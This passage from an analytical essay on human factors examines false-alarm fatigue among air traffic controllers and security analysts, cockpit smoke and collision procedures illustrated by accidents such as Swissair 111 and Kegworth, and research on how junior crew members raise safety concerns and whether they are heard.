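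Wickens and colleagues tested that suspicion in 2009 with radar records from five US air traffic facilities. They took 497 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft may come too close, and classified each as true or false. They then checked whether an aircraft changed course in response, how long the response took, and whether the aircraft came closer than the rules allow. They found that 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to the true ones, which suggests that controllers had not learned to disregard alerts.

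This is good evidence that a high rate of false alerts doesn't inevitably make experienced people stop responding. It conflicts with the laboratory work less than it appears to, because a 47% false-alert rate means 53% of alerts were true, well above the 25% at which Getty's participants slowed down. The study can't show what the same controllers would do if nine alerts in ten were false.

Controllers can also check an alert at a glance, because the radar display that carries it shows both aircraft. This makes their job more like Manzey's second experiment than the first. Because they are already watching the traffic, they sometimes act independently of the alert, as in the cases from Allendoerfer and colleagues. If a controller has already turned one of the aircraft, the record may show no response to the alert even though the controller has dealt with the problem. In *Human Factors Analysis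 of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a 2007 report from the same researchers, most alerts received no response, and many of them were very brief. A low response rate is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped paying attention.

A late response is just as ambiguous, because the controller may have been waiting for more information. Manzey and colleagues draw on Allendoerfer's work to describe the decision in two stages. The operator first judges whether the alarm is reliable enough to obey at once or unreliable enough to ignore, and looks for more evidence only if it is neither. A log of response times shows the same fifteen-second delay whether the controller was checking the aircraft's paths or waiting out of boredom.

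The study also covered only five facilities, and any differences between them in traffic, staffing or equipment could have hidden an effect. It could not have ruled out rare lapses either. About 263 of the 497 alerts were true. If controllers wrongly disregarded one true alert in a thousand, the chance of finding no such case among 263 would be better than three in four. Lapses that rare might still cause an accident eventually, so the absence of a general cry-wolf effect doesn't show that false alerts played no part in the accidents that worried the FAA.

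False alerts of one kind might also weaken the response to alerts of another kind. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of upper airspace in West Africa, recorded 315 short-term conflict alerts in 11 months, or roughly one a day. It warns that if false conflict alerts are frequent and sound the same as low-altitude warnings, controllers may come to disregard both. This prediction is plausible, and giving the two alerts different sounds would be a simple precaution.

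### Security analysts

Analysts who watch computer networks for intruders face a much worse ratio of alarms to actual incidents than controllers do. At the University of North Carolina Wilmington, the monitoring system raised about 100 alarms a day and flagged about 10,000 "notable behaviors", while there were two to four actual incidents. The figures come from *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), a thesis by an analyst who worked there.

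Roden built a simulated alarm system and asked 52 people to decide which alarms to escalate. Each alarm concerned "impossible travel", in which the same user appears to log in from two distant cities within a short time. The cause may be a stolen password or just a private network connection that disguises the user's location. One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, while the other saw two true alarms and 48 false ones. Roden excluded one person who had failed an attention check before comparing the groups.

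| Average result | 50% false alarms | 96% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated | 84% | 98% |
| False alarms correctly dismissed | 68% | 74% |
| Share of escalated alarms that were true | 75% | 17% |
| Time to finish | 14.0 minutes | 19.3 minutes |

Roden had expected people to do worse when more of the alarms were false. Most of the drop in the third row comes from the larger share of false alarms itself, so it does little to confirm this. If the first group had faced two true alarms and 48 false ones with exactly the same skill, it would have escalated about 1.7 true alarms and 15 false ones, and only about 10% of its escalations would have been real. The second group seems to have judged individual alarms at least as well as the first.

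Roden suggests that analysts who see mostly harmless activity learn what normal looks like, which makes an attack stand out. This may be right, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The second group's high detection rate is based on two true alarms per person, one of which Roden designed to be obvious. Nearly all the participants were novices, mostly students earning course credit or a raffle entry, and the two with security experience were both in the first group. The extra time is also hard to interpret, because people who volunteered individually worked more slowly than students recruited in class, and most of the volunteers were in the second group.

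The cry-wolf effect also had little chance to develop under these conditions. Participants spent about 17 minutes on the task, had no other work to do and lost nothing by escalating. As Roden describes the main task, they were not told which alarms had been false, so they could not learn from those alarms to distrust later ones. A real analyst may work through such alarms for months, and a senior colleague will complain if the analyst escalates too many.

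An earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, which Roden discusses, suggests the opposite, because participants were less likely to spot malicious emails when they were rarer. Roden thinks the results may differ because ordinary people know email much better than network alarms. Until someone tests experienced analysts over long shifts, neither result is a reliable basis for estimating how many real intrusions they dismiss.

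### What the remedies cost

An organisation troubled by false alarms can raise the threshold at which the alarm sounds. The detector then misses more real problems, but staff may still respond to more real problems overall. The share they act on is the share the detector catches multiplied by the share of true alarms they answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensitive setting catches 95% of problems but gives so many false alarms that staff answer only half its alarms. They then act on about 48% of the problems. If a stricter setting catches only 80% but staff answer 90% of its alarms, they act on 72%. If staff would answer every alarm anyway, the sensitive setting is better, at 95% against 80%. An organisation therefore needs to know how its own staff respond before it changes the setting, and the air traffic study shows that it can't safely assume the cry-wolf effect.

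The stricter setting can also take attention from other work, because staff who discover that the system misses things will start watching the raw data themselves, as Dixon's students did. If they are too busy to do so, as in Manzey's fourth experiment, they may keep assuming that no alarm means no problem, and nobody will check the data.

Graded alarms show how likely a problem is, for instance with amber for "possible" and red for "probable". The evidence for them is mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite experiments in which graded alarms considerably improved decisions when people had no other information. Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from three levels over two among pilots who could see the traffic for themselves. In their first experiment, graded alerts sped up responses when the tracking task was easy and slowed them when it was hard.

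One reason for the poor result in that experiment may be that a red warning gave pilots very little extra certainty. With the ordinary alert, 78% of warnings were true. With the graded one, 81% of red warnings and 48% of amber ones were true, so an amber warning was about as likely to be false as true. Grading can help only if the levels differ enough to call for different responses, for example if red means stop and amber means check within five minutes. The designer also has to set two thresholds instead of one, and busy people may learn to treat amber as permission to wait.

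Giving people quick access to the raw evidence has the best laboratory support of the three, since it nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect in Manzey's second experiment. The main drawback was the time it took. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, students who could check them completed about 19% fewer supply orders than students in the first experiment, who could not. In the group with the least reliable alarms, nine in ten checks found nothing wrong.

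The laboratory check was also unusually good. It was always correct, and the container stayed put while the student looked, so a slow check did no harm. A suspected intruder, however, may have altered the logs and can carry on while an analyst reads them. The experiments show that people with spare time will check unreliable alarms when checking is easy, but not whether they stop checking soon enough when the danger is growing.

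Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the decision away from the operator when nobody can check an alarm and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. A binding instruction to respond to every alarm prevents both probability matching and deliberate neglect, as long as people follow it. The organisation must then respond to false alarms too, and may have to override an operator who correctly believes that nothing is wrong. Airlines already accept these drawbacks for certain cockpit warnings.

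## When flight crews must act first and when they may check

If a cockpit system warns airline pilots that they are about to hit another aircraft or the ground, they must manoeuvre at once and find out the reason later. If they smell smoke and can't tell where it comes from, they get no automated instruction, and for a long time their checklists began with a search for the source. A fire aboard a Swissair flight in 1998 did much to change that practice. An accident in England in 1989 helps to explain why a rule to act at once can't simply replace the search.

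### Warnings that leave no time to check

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks other aircraft by the signals from their transponders. If one is about to come dangerously close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or change the rate of climb or descent. TCAS times the advisory for a pilot who begins to respond within five seconds. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says in its guidance that crews must respond immediately. OPSGROUP, a network of people who work in flight operations, summarises the international rule as a duty to follow the advisory unless a greater danger, such as high ground or a stall, makes that unsafe.

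This rule is so strict because checking first would almost never be worth the delay, even if a collision were unlikely. A needless manoeuvre usually causes a small change of height and some spilled drinks, while a collision could kill everyone on two aircraft. To check, the pilots would have to find the other aircraft by eye, perhaps at night or in cloud, with less than a minute to spare. They also don't need to know why the other aircraft is there, because the advisory already includes the manoeuvre needed to avoid it.

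A pilot who wants to continue despite an advisory must justify doing so. US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

Flight crews must usually act on a terrain warning before checking it. When a recorded voice calls "pull up", the pilots apply full power and climb. Airline manuals commonly let them treat the warning as a caution only in daylight with the ground clearly in view, when they can check at a glance.

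Pilots often do not follow collision advisories. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from a study of nine million flight hours to see what aircraft did after an advisory. They classified 38% of advisories as followed and 58% as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. According to OPSGROUP's account of the research, which covered 12 months of flights over central Europe, 34% of the aircraft moved the wrong way.

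Twelve seconds after an advisory, crews were following a markedly higher share of advisories, but they were still flying almost a third incorrectly. Many crews had apparently responded late rather than disobeyed, but a late response matters when the system allows five seconds. Some of the wrong-way movements may also have been due to momentum. An aircraft that is climbing when its crew is told to descend keeps climbing for a moment, and an early radar reading could count that as a manoeuvre in the wrong direction. Radar also cannot show whether a crew had the other aircraft in sight.

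*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports that pilots in test runs complied, on average, for 96.6% of the time that an advisory lasted, but complied fully in only 68% of the runs. A pilot who starts a little late can do well on the first measure and fail the second, so a compliance rate means little without its definition. A training programme helped, while changes to the cockpit's traffic display made no significant difference.

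According to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, crews may hesitate because they are reluctant to depart from a controller's clearance or because they fear that the regulator will question them afterwards. Neither reason is about false alarms, so more accurate warnings would not remove them.

### Twenty minutes on Swissair 111

Burian (2015), in *Un-alerted Smoke and Fire*, explains that aircraft typically have no alerts for toxic fumes or for smoke from electrical and air conditioning systems, because reliable ones are difficult to build. Pilots have to detect these hazards by sight and smell.

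Swissair Flight 111 left New York for Geneva on the evening of 2 September 1998 with 215 passengers and 14 crew. Both pilots were also instructors on the aircraft, an MD-11, and the captain taught the simulator session in which crews practise the checklist for smoke of unknown origin. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reconstructed what happened in its *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*.

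About 53 minutes after take-off, at 33,000 feet, the first officer mentioned an unusual smell. About 20 seconds later the captain saw something, probably a little smoke, behind and above them. The first officer got up to look, and within a minute of the first smell he reported that there was nothing more up there. The captain called in a flight attendant, who could smell the odour in the cockpit but had noticed nothing in the cabin. Less than two minutes after the first smell, the captain asked, "Air conditioning, is it?" and the first officer agreed.

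The smoke came back after two and a half minutes, and the pilots began to consider where they could land. At 3 minutes 37 seconds the captain made a "Pan Pan" call, which signals an urgent problem short of an emergency. He asked for Boston, about 300 nautical miles behind them. The controller offered Halifax, Nova Scotia, less than 60 miles ahead. The pilots accepted, and five minutes after the first smell they began to descend.

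The pilots descended quickly, but not as fast as they would have in an emergency. The Halifax charts were in a bag out of their reach, which a flight attendant had to move for them. The captain told the cabin crew to expect a landing in 20 to 30 minutes and said he was about to start a checklist. At nine minutes the aircraft was 30 miles from the runway but still at about 21,000 feet, and the first officer told the controller they needed more distance to descend. At ten minutes the pilots decided to dump fuel because the aircraft was too heavy for a normal landing. They discussed whether to land instead, then agreed to turn south, away from the airport and towards the sea.

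Twelve minutes after the first smell, the captain confirmed that he was on the checklist for air conditioning smoke. About a minute later he switched off power to the cabin, the first item on a different checklist, for smoke of unknown origin. Twenty-four seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and other systems began to fail in quick succession. At 14 minutes both pilots declared an emergency. Within another minute the captain had referred to something burning, the first officer had said that his side was all dark, and the recorders had stopped. The aircraft hit the water 20 minutes and 40 seconds after the first smell, killing everyone on board.

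The fire was above the cockpit ceiling, where an electrical arc had most likely ignited the covering of some insulation blankets. A little smoke probably entered the cockpit near an air conditioning outlet, then thinned out for a while as the flames moved towards the rear. The space above the ceiling had no smoke detector, and the pilots would not have known how much flammable material it contained. The Board concluded that other crews would probably have interpreted the signs the same way. Pilots and regulators generally regarded air conditioning smoke as no immediate threat. Rushing down to an unfamiliar airport at night, with meal service under way, had its own dangers.

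An immediate diversion would not have saved the aircraft. The Board calculated that a perfect emergency descent, begun just after the Pan Pan call, would have reached the runway no earlier than 0127 Universal Time, about 16 minutes after the first smell. Systems had begun to fail after 13 and a half minutes. Any turn to lose height would have added minutes to the descent. Even if the pilots had reached the runway, fire damage to the slats, and possibly to the brakes and spoilers, might have made it impossible to stop.

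This finding applies from the first smell onward, including the minutes before the call, probably because the aircraft was already heading roughly towards Halifax at more than eight miles a minute. If the pilots had decided to divert three minutes sooner, they would have had longer to prepare but reached the airport at about the same time.

The investigators still found fault with the checklists, although they classed these faults as risks, not causes of the accident. Checklists of this kind could take 20 to 30 minutes to complete, and both Swissair's version and Boeing's left preparations for landing until the end. Burian, in *Emergency and Abnormal Situations*, a presentation from a NASA project, cites the Board's study of 15 in-flight fires between 1967 and 1998. On average, the aircraft crashed, ditched or made a forced landing 17 minutes after the fire was detected. A crew with a typical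 fire of that kind could not have finished a 20-minute checklist, let alone landed afterwards. The study appears to cover only fires that ended badly, so it shows how little time a crew may have if a strange smell is a fire, but not how likely the smell is to be one.

### Air Canada 797

Waiting probably led to deaths on Air Canada Flight 797, a DC-9 that caught fire in the area of the rear lavatory while flying over the United States in June 1983. Someone told the captain that the smoke was lessening, and this delayed the start of an emergency descent by five and a half minutes, according to Burian. The pilots landed near Covington, Kentucky, but toxic gases had built up in the cabin. A flash fire broke out soon after landing, and 23 passengers died.

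The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had underestimated the fire, and judged that the time they took to evaluate it and decide on an emergency descent had made the accident more severe. Burian describes the cabin crew's first attempts to assess and fight the fire as inadequate, and notes that air traffic control identified the wrong radar target as the aircraft in trouble.

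Both crews delayed their descent by about the same amount of time, but the delay probably mattered only on the Air Canada flight. Its pilots landed while people in the cabin were still alive, so a few minutes could make a difference. Swissair's pilots were too far from a runway for any decision to help. Neither crew could have known this at the time, so it is risky to judge a rule about smoke by how one flight ended.

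Both crews also had reason to think the smoke was clearing. But on Swissair 111, the smoke disappeared within a minute while the fire spread unseen. Even an accurate report that smoke is lessening is therefore a weak reason to stop preparing for the worst.

### The 2005 checklist template

Before 2005, airline handbooks often contained separate checklists for air conditioning smoke, electrical smoke, cabin smoke and so on, so a crew had to decide what kind of smoke it was before choosing one. Some crews misjudged the source and worked through the wrong checklist. Advice to divert came at the end, if it appeared at all. *Integrated Checklists for Un-alerted Smoke, Fire, and Fumes* (Burian, 2016) credits Swissair 111, almost more than any earlier accident, with bringing the industry together to rethink this approach. An industry committee drew up a new template, which the Flight Safety Foundation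 published in 2005.

The template is for a single checklist that covers every type of smoke that triggers no alert. It opens with a reminder that the crew may have to divert. The pilots then put on oxygen masks and goggles if they need them and make sure they can talk to each other and to the cabin. Next they switch off or isolate the equipment that has most often caused smoke on that type of aircraft, without first working out whether it is the cause. These first steps must be quick, simple and reversible, and must not make the situation worse or interfere with later checks.

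If the source of the smoke is obvious and easy to put out, such as food burning in a galley oven, the crew deals with it. They can avoid diverting only if they can see that it is out, and they can then consider restoring the power. Otherwise, they head for the nearest suitable airport before starting the slower search through one system after another, which they may end early if the smoke thins.

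The requirement that the first steps do no harm is hard to meet, because even a simple, reversible step can have side effects. On Swissair 111, cutting cabin power also switched off fans that had been drawing air above the ceiling towards the rear, and the air then flowed forward, towards the cockpit. The fire had already been spreading for at least 13 minutes, so cutting the power was not the original cause of the failures that followed, but it may have brought smoke and heat to the pilots sooner.

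To find out how far airlines had adopted the template, Burian examined 11 handbooks that seven North American airlines used on five types of aircraft.

| | Earlier approach | 2005 template | Handbooks in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a checklist | Identify the type of smoke first | One checklist for every type | 10 of 11 had one main checklist |
| Isolating likely causes | After choosing by type | Near the start, without diagnosis | In all 10 main checklists |
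| Diverting | Last, if mentioned | Reminder at the start, instruction before the detailed search | Instruction at or near the start in 3, in the middle in 7 |

Many checklists went further than the template on diversion. Five included an explicit instruction not to delay the diversion or landing to finish the remaining items. The template has no such instruction. It is meant to achieve the same thing by having crews divert while they continue the checklist, and by letting them skip the detailed search if they are about to land. None of the ten checklists included the instruction about skipping the search as written, although one came close.

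The exceptions were mostly on one regional jet, the CRJ700. Much like the old approach, both of its checklists required pilots to guess which system was causing the smoke and deal only with that one, even if the smoke continued. In one, they also had to complete as many items as possible before turning to the checklists for descent and landing, which Burian warned could delay the landing. At the opposite extreme, the other required them to abandon the search and concentrate on landing if they couldn't identify the source after the first steps.

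A crew that never found the source would still have to read or carry out between 42 and 164 checklist items, depending on the handbook, including notes and warnings as well as actions. The order of the first few lines could also cause trouble. One Boeing 777 checklist began with the reminder about diverting, followed by steps that pilots perform from memory before they open the checklist. Burian points out that pilots might look for the first step they had not yet done and never see the reminder.

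The results suggest that the template's main ideas had spread widely within about ten years, at least in a small North American sample. They are weaker evidence that crews now land sooner, because Burian studied what airlines had written rather than what pilots did when they encountered smoke.

### When acting quickly goes wrong

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737 flying from London to Belfast began to shake, and smoke and fumes reached the cockpit. A fan blade in the left engine had broken. The pilots decided that the right engine was at fault, partly because of the captain's understanding of how the engines supplied air to the cabin, and they throttled it back within about 20 seconds. The shaking eased, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis, so they shut the right engine down. Several people in the cabin had seen flames from the left engine, but nobody told the pilots. The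 damaged left engine kept running at low power during the descent, then failed on the approach to East Midlands Airport. The aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth, and 47 people died.

British investigators criticised how quickly the pilots had acted. They concluded that a longer look at the engine instruments should have shown which engine was failing. The aircraft could still fly on its healthy engine, so the pilots had time to check.

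Acting before diagnosis is safest when the same action suits every likely cause. Diverting, for example, is sensible whether smoke comes from an oven, a faulty fan or burning insulation. When different causes call for opposite actions, as when a crew must decide which engine to shut down, a mistaken diagnosis can turn a manageable problem into an accident.

A step that the crew can undo may still mislead them about what it achieved. At Kegworth, the pilots throttled back an engine, which was quick and reversible, as the template's first steps would later have to be. The shaking eased, and they took this as a sign that they had chosen the damaged engine. It had probably eased because they had also disconnected the automatic throttle, which let the damaged engine settle.

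Performing steps from memory leads to another kind of error. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study by the US transport department's Volpe Center, reviews several experiments on this. In one, 16 Boeing 737 pilots sat in front of a poster of a cockpit and tried to recall the immediate actions for various failures. Although they were under little stress, they had trouble identifying the failure and choosing the right procedure, and made mistakes recalling the steps. In another, crews in simulated flights worked either from memory or from a short printed checklist. Those with the checklist took longer but made fewer errors, and instructors rated them higher.

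The US aviation regulator advises airlines that, where possible, crews should not have to perform emergency steps from memory. If memory steps are necessary, there should be no more than three, and none should depend on a condition. A collision advisory avoids much of this difficulty because the system gives the crew the action to take, which happens in few other emergencies.

Needless diversions also have drawbacks, and Burian's presentation lists fuel use, unhappy passengers, disrupted schedules for aircraft and crews, and injuries during evacuations. These alone would rarely justify staying in the air. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that losing an airliner is 20,000 times as bad as a diversion. Crews should then divert once the chance of losing the aircraft by continuing reaches about 1 in 20,000, which means diverting for smells that are almost always harmless.

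A hurried landing can also cause an accident, and this may matter more than the fuel. If such a landing had a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the aircraft, the expected loss from landing needlessly would be three times as large, and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 6,700. The Swissair pilots seem to have weighed the danger similarly. Their reasoning was sound given their belief that the smoke posed little risk and an unprepared landing posed more.

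Starting a diversion early reduces this conflict and usually makes the landing safer, because the crew has more time to find the charts, prepare the cabin and plan the approach.

### Knowing when to stop checking

Crews that have time to check may not notice when it runs out. Chandra and colleagues examined 20 incident reports from a public US database and five well-known accidents. In the incident reports, they found that pilots have difficulty deciding when to stop troubleshooting a fault and start planning to divert, a finding they describe as new. Twenty reports are too few to show how often this happens, and they interpreted accounts of events rather than measuring responses.

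The difficulty is understandable because faults are common. Chandra and colleagues cite an industry working group that identified malfunctions as a threat in 20% of normal flights. Most troubleshooting must therefore end well, and a pilot who has patiently worked through many small faults has good reason to expect to solve the next one the same way. The researchers found that experienced crews in the five accidents made timely and effective decisions, and judged that time pressure and a high workload affected how crews responded.

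Crews may check for too long because of plan continuation, the tendency to keep to a plan while signs against it build up. The NASA psychologist Judith Orasanu and her colleagues reviewed airline accidents in which US investigators had identified errors in the crew's decisions. The most common error was continuing with the original plan when conditions suggested changing it. They proposed that the signs were often ambiguous and arrived gradually, so no single one seemed to justify a change. Pressure to arrive on time or save fuel could also encourage crews to continue.

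Accident records probably make crews' decisions to continue look more unreasonable than they were. The records leave out flights that continued in similar conditions and landed safely, so they can't show how often continuing is a mistake. The warning signs also look clearer to a reader who knows how the flight ended.

Swissair 111 is a doubtful example of plan continuation for the same reason. The pilots gave up their original plan within five minutes. When they later turned away from Halifax to dump fuel, the instruments had shown no failures and nobody had reported smoke in the cabin. The Canadian investigators found the crew's preparations consistent with being unaware of the fire. A prompt to reconsider the plan might not have helped, since the pilots had little of the new evidence that a smoke detector above the ceiling would have given them.

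The 2005 template in effect sets a deadline for confirmation, tied to a step in the checklist rather than a set time. If the pilots have not seen the source put out by the time they reach the instruction to divert, they must treat the fire as real and head for an airport while they keep looking. They therefore don't have to judge, under stress, whether they have searched long enough.

The latest moment a crew can turn for an airport is the time the aircraft will stay controllable minus the time needed to land. If a crew has the average 17 minutes from the first sign of fire and needs 13 minutes to land, roughly the Board's figure for the fastest possible descent by Swissair 111, it can spend about four minutes checking, or less if the aircraft becomes hard to control before the 17 minutes are up. On Swissair 111 itself, the latest moment to turn had passed before anyone smelled anything,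 because systems began to fail about three minutes before the aircraft could have reached the runway.

Pilots can't tell how long a hidden fire will leave them, even if they can work out how far away the airport is, so there is good reason to tie the deadline to a step near the start of the checklist instead of a fixed number of minutes. This works less well if many items come before that step, or if some of them involve waiting. Seven of the checklists in Burian's study included timed waits. After changing the air conditioning settings, for instance, a crew typically has to wait two to five minutes to see whether the smoke clears. Four of the checklists set a two-minute wait but let the crew move on sooner if the smoke was getting worse.

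A deadline this early is tolerable because a crew that starts to divert can still return to its route, losing only some fuel and time. If the crew waits, it may never recover the minutes spent flying away from a runway. Five of the ten main checklists explicitly allowed the flight to continue if the crew could see that the source was out and the smoke was decreasing.

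## Raising a concern and being heard

Airlines write smoke checklists for pilots, who can act on what they notice. Most people who notice something wrong at work have to get someone else to act. They may never mention it, or mention it so mildly that the listener misses the point. The listener may also ignore a clear warning.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in questionnaires in a small room and, after a few minutes, let smoke in through a vent in the wall. Some students were alone. Others sat with two accomplices of the experimenters. The accomplices glanced up at the smoke and went back to their forms. The rest sat in groups of three students. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror and ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes.

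According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with the two accomplices. Among the groups of three ordinary students, someone reported it in three out of eight (38%). If each member had decided independently and been as likely to report it as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups.

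Most students who stayed in their seats said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for something harmless, such as steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Other people's calm had helped persuade them of this. They apparently kept quiet because they saw no emergency, rather than recognising one and failing to report it.

A companion experiment points to a different cause. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, had students overhear what sounded like another student having an epileptic seizure. They couldn't see any other listeners, so they couldn't be reassured by seeing others stay calm. Of those who thought they alone could hear it, 85% tried to help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. Darley and Latané concluded that the presence of others made each person feel less responsible. *Bystander Effect*,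 from the open research training project FORRT, calls this diffusion of responsibility and distinguishes it from the inhibiting effect of seeing others do nothing.

Later experiments have mostly supported the general finding. Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled results from more than 7,700 people in 2011 and found that the presence of bystanders reduced helping on average, though less in dangerous emergencies. The exact percentages from the smoke-filled room experiment are less reliable, because only ten students sat with the accomplices and one more report would have doubled the 10% reporting rate.

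None of the students had the job of watching for smoke, so the experiment is a better guide to a shared dashboard that nobody owns than to a cockpit. Assigning each alarm to a named person should reduce diffusion of responsibility. It would help less when someone sees that colleagues are calm and concludes that nothing is wrong. Asking people for their judgements separately, before they confer, might help in that case.

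### Why juniors soften what they say

Pilots have a duty to watch each other, but they still fail to correct each other's mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 to which the crew had contributed, and found that in three-quarters of them a pilot had failed to monitor or challenge a colleague. Fischer and Orasanu (1999) studied how pilots word such a challenge. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* describes the experiments in detail.

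The researchers gave 69 captains and 88 first officers from US airlines eight written scenarios in which the other pilot, who was flying, had made a mistake. In one, the aircraft was heading for a storm 25 miles away. The pilots wrote down exactly what they would say. The most direct answer was a command, such as "Turn 30° right." A "crew obligation statement" said that "we" needed to turn. The least direct was a hint, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean", which mentions the storm on the radar but leaves the other pilot to work out what to do.

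Captains used commands three times as often as first officers, who used hints three times as often as captains. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Communication* reports an earlier count, based on a slightly smaller sample and different categories, in which commands made up 36% of captains' requests and 10% of first officers'.

First officers became more direct when the danger was greater. Commands, obligation statements and suggestions made up 24% of their responses in low-risk scenarios and 47% in high-risk ones. But hints were still their most common choice, and in high-risk scenarios they hinted more when the captain's mistake was embarrassing. The difference between ranks was smaller among 376 pilots from three European countries but followed the same pattern.

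A hint lets a first officer point out a problem without challenging the captain's authority to decide what to do. But the captain may mistake politeness for doubt. People also speak tentatively when they are unsure, so the captain can't tell from the wording alone whether the first officer thinks the chance of danger is small or large. Fischer cites an analysis of cockpit conversations by the linguist Charlotte Linde, who found that captains were less likely to act on first officers' suggestions when these were indirect.

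Before an Air Florida jet took off and crashed into the Potomac River in January 1982, the first officer remarked several times on the ice and suggested checking the wings again. The captain replied that they would be leaving soon. During the take-off run, the first officer said that the engine readings weren't right, and the captain contradicted him. The first officer repeated his doubt, then added, "Ah, maybe it is." The readings were wrong because a frozen sensor made the engines appear to be producing more power than they were.

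Giving more commands may not be the best way for first officers to be heard. When 63 pilots rated possible wordings, they judged obligation statements more effective than commands, even in dangerous situations. They also preferred requests that came with a reason. "We need to turn right, there's a storm ahead" is both clear and easy for a captain to accept. The pilots rated hints fairly highly too, which is hard to reconcile with Linde's findings. But they were reading the hints on paper, and might have missed them in a busy cockpit. The scenarios also covered only a pilot's first attempt to raise a concern, so they don't show what first officers do when a hint fails.

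### Avianca 52

On 25 January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca arrived near New York in bad weather. Controllers put it in a holding pattern three times, for 77 minutes in all. Towards the end, the first officer radioed a controller that they needed "priority", could hold for about five more minutes, and no longer had enough fuel to reach Boston, their backup airport. The controllers who took over the flight heard that it could hold for about five more minutes, but not that it could no longer reach Boston.

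The crew's first attempt to land failed. The captain told the first officer to tell the controller that they had an emergency. The first officer acknowledged the controller's instructions, said they would try again, and added that they were running out of fuel. When the captain checked, the first officer said he had passed the message on. The controller then proposed a route that would take them about 15 miles out before turning back, and asked whether that was fine with them and their fuel. "I guess so," the first officer replied, and thanked him. The engines stopped a few minutes later, and the aircraft crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board.

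Everyone in this chain had passed on something true. But only the word "emergency" would have obliged the controllers to clear a path to the runway. "Priority" had no agreed meaning, and many crews are low on fuel when they arrive. The captain couldn't correct the message because he believed the first officer had already declared an emergency. The US investigators blamed the crew for managing the fuel badly and failing to declare an emergency. They also listed the lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor.

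Softened speech was probably only part of the problem. The first officer was speaking a second language, late in a tiring flight, to controllers whose attention was divided among many aircraft. Ambiguous messages were also common in aviation generally. The Flight Safety Foundation cites a 1981 analysis of 28,000 incident reports from US pilots and controllers, more than 70% of which involved problems passing on information. The reports were voluntary, so the figure isn't a rate for all flights.

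### Who stays silent

Bienefeld and Grote asked 1,751 crew members at a European airline how often they had spoken up about safety. *Silence That May Kill* (2012) reports that crew members kept silent in half of the episodes in which they could have spoken up. The figures by rank below come from a second-hand summary in the blog *Speaking Up?* (2017). Their average and rank order match the published abstract.

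| Rank | People | Average share of occasions on which they spoke up | Two most common reasons for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 261 | 87% | Damaging a relationship (53%), effect on others (24%) |
| First officer | 334 | 31% | Damaging a relationship (43%), futility (33%) |
| Purser | 307 | 28% | Conflict between efficiency and safety (70%), punishment (67%) |
| Flight attendant | 849 | 58% | Punishment (81%), futility (51%) |

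Each person could give several reasons, all relating to one occasion they remembered. Captains have nobody above them in the aircraft, so their 87% probably reflects easier conversations than the other figures do.

The low figure for pursers may matter most, because a purser leads the cabin crew and often relays their concerns to the pilots. If flight attendants told the purser about 58% of their concerns and the purser passed on 28% of those, about 16% would reach the pilots. The survey didn't trace individual messages, so this calculation only illustrates how losses at each step compound.

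In March 1989 a flight attendant on an Air Ontario jet at Dryden, Canada, saw wet snow building up on the wings before take-off. She didn't call the cockpit because she felt pilots didn't welcome such information from cabin crew. The aircraft crashed and 24 people died. The Flight Safety Foundation describes another case, involving smoke, in which the captain took flight attendants' reports seriously only after an off-duty first officer confirmed them.

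People who keep quiet at the airline are often aboard the aircraft they are worried about. The earlier calculations showed how someone might ignore a real danger because the harm falls on strangers, but that can't fully explain their silence. A reprimand may seem far more likely than a crash, and most odd signs do turn out to be harmless. The survey covered only one airline and relied on memory, and people may well remember an embarrassing silence better than a routine remark.

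### What the accident recordings show

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, so it did not rely on people's memories. Research assistants read 14,128 remarks by captains, first officers and flight engineers. They marked every remark that raised a possible danger (safety voice) and judged how colleagues responded in the next three turns of conversation (safety listening).

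In the recorded conversations from 172 accidents, someone in the flight crew spoke up about a danger in all but two, one of which was an Air India flight destroyed by a bomb. On average, 14% of the crew's remarks raised a danger. These findings don't fit the common belief that accidents happen because juniors say nothing.

Noort and colleagues scored responses as −1 for rejection, 0 for no response, 1 for verbal agreement and 2 for immediate action. The average was 0.89, close to verbal agreement. They found only favourable responses in 82 accidents and repeated poor ones in 33. These figures suggest that crews usually listened, although the researchers write in their discussion that crews "often" ignored or rejected concerns. Junior crew members received less favourable responses than captains. On a cargo flight, Kalitta 808, a flight engineer warned twice that the aircraft was losing speed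 while the others were looking for a light near the runway, and the aircraft stalled and crashed.

Crews that listened poorly also raised fewer concerns, though listening accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Noort and colleagues compared accidents by the airline's country, using an index of how far people there accept unequal power. When a country scored 50 points higher on the index, the odds that a junior's remark raised a danger were about a third lower. But captains in higher-scoring countries did not respond worse to juniors.

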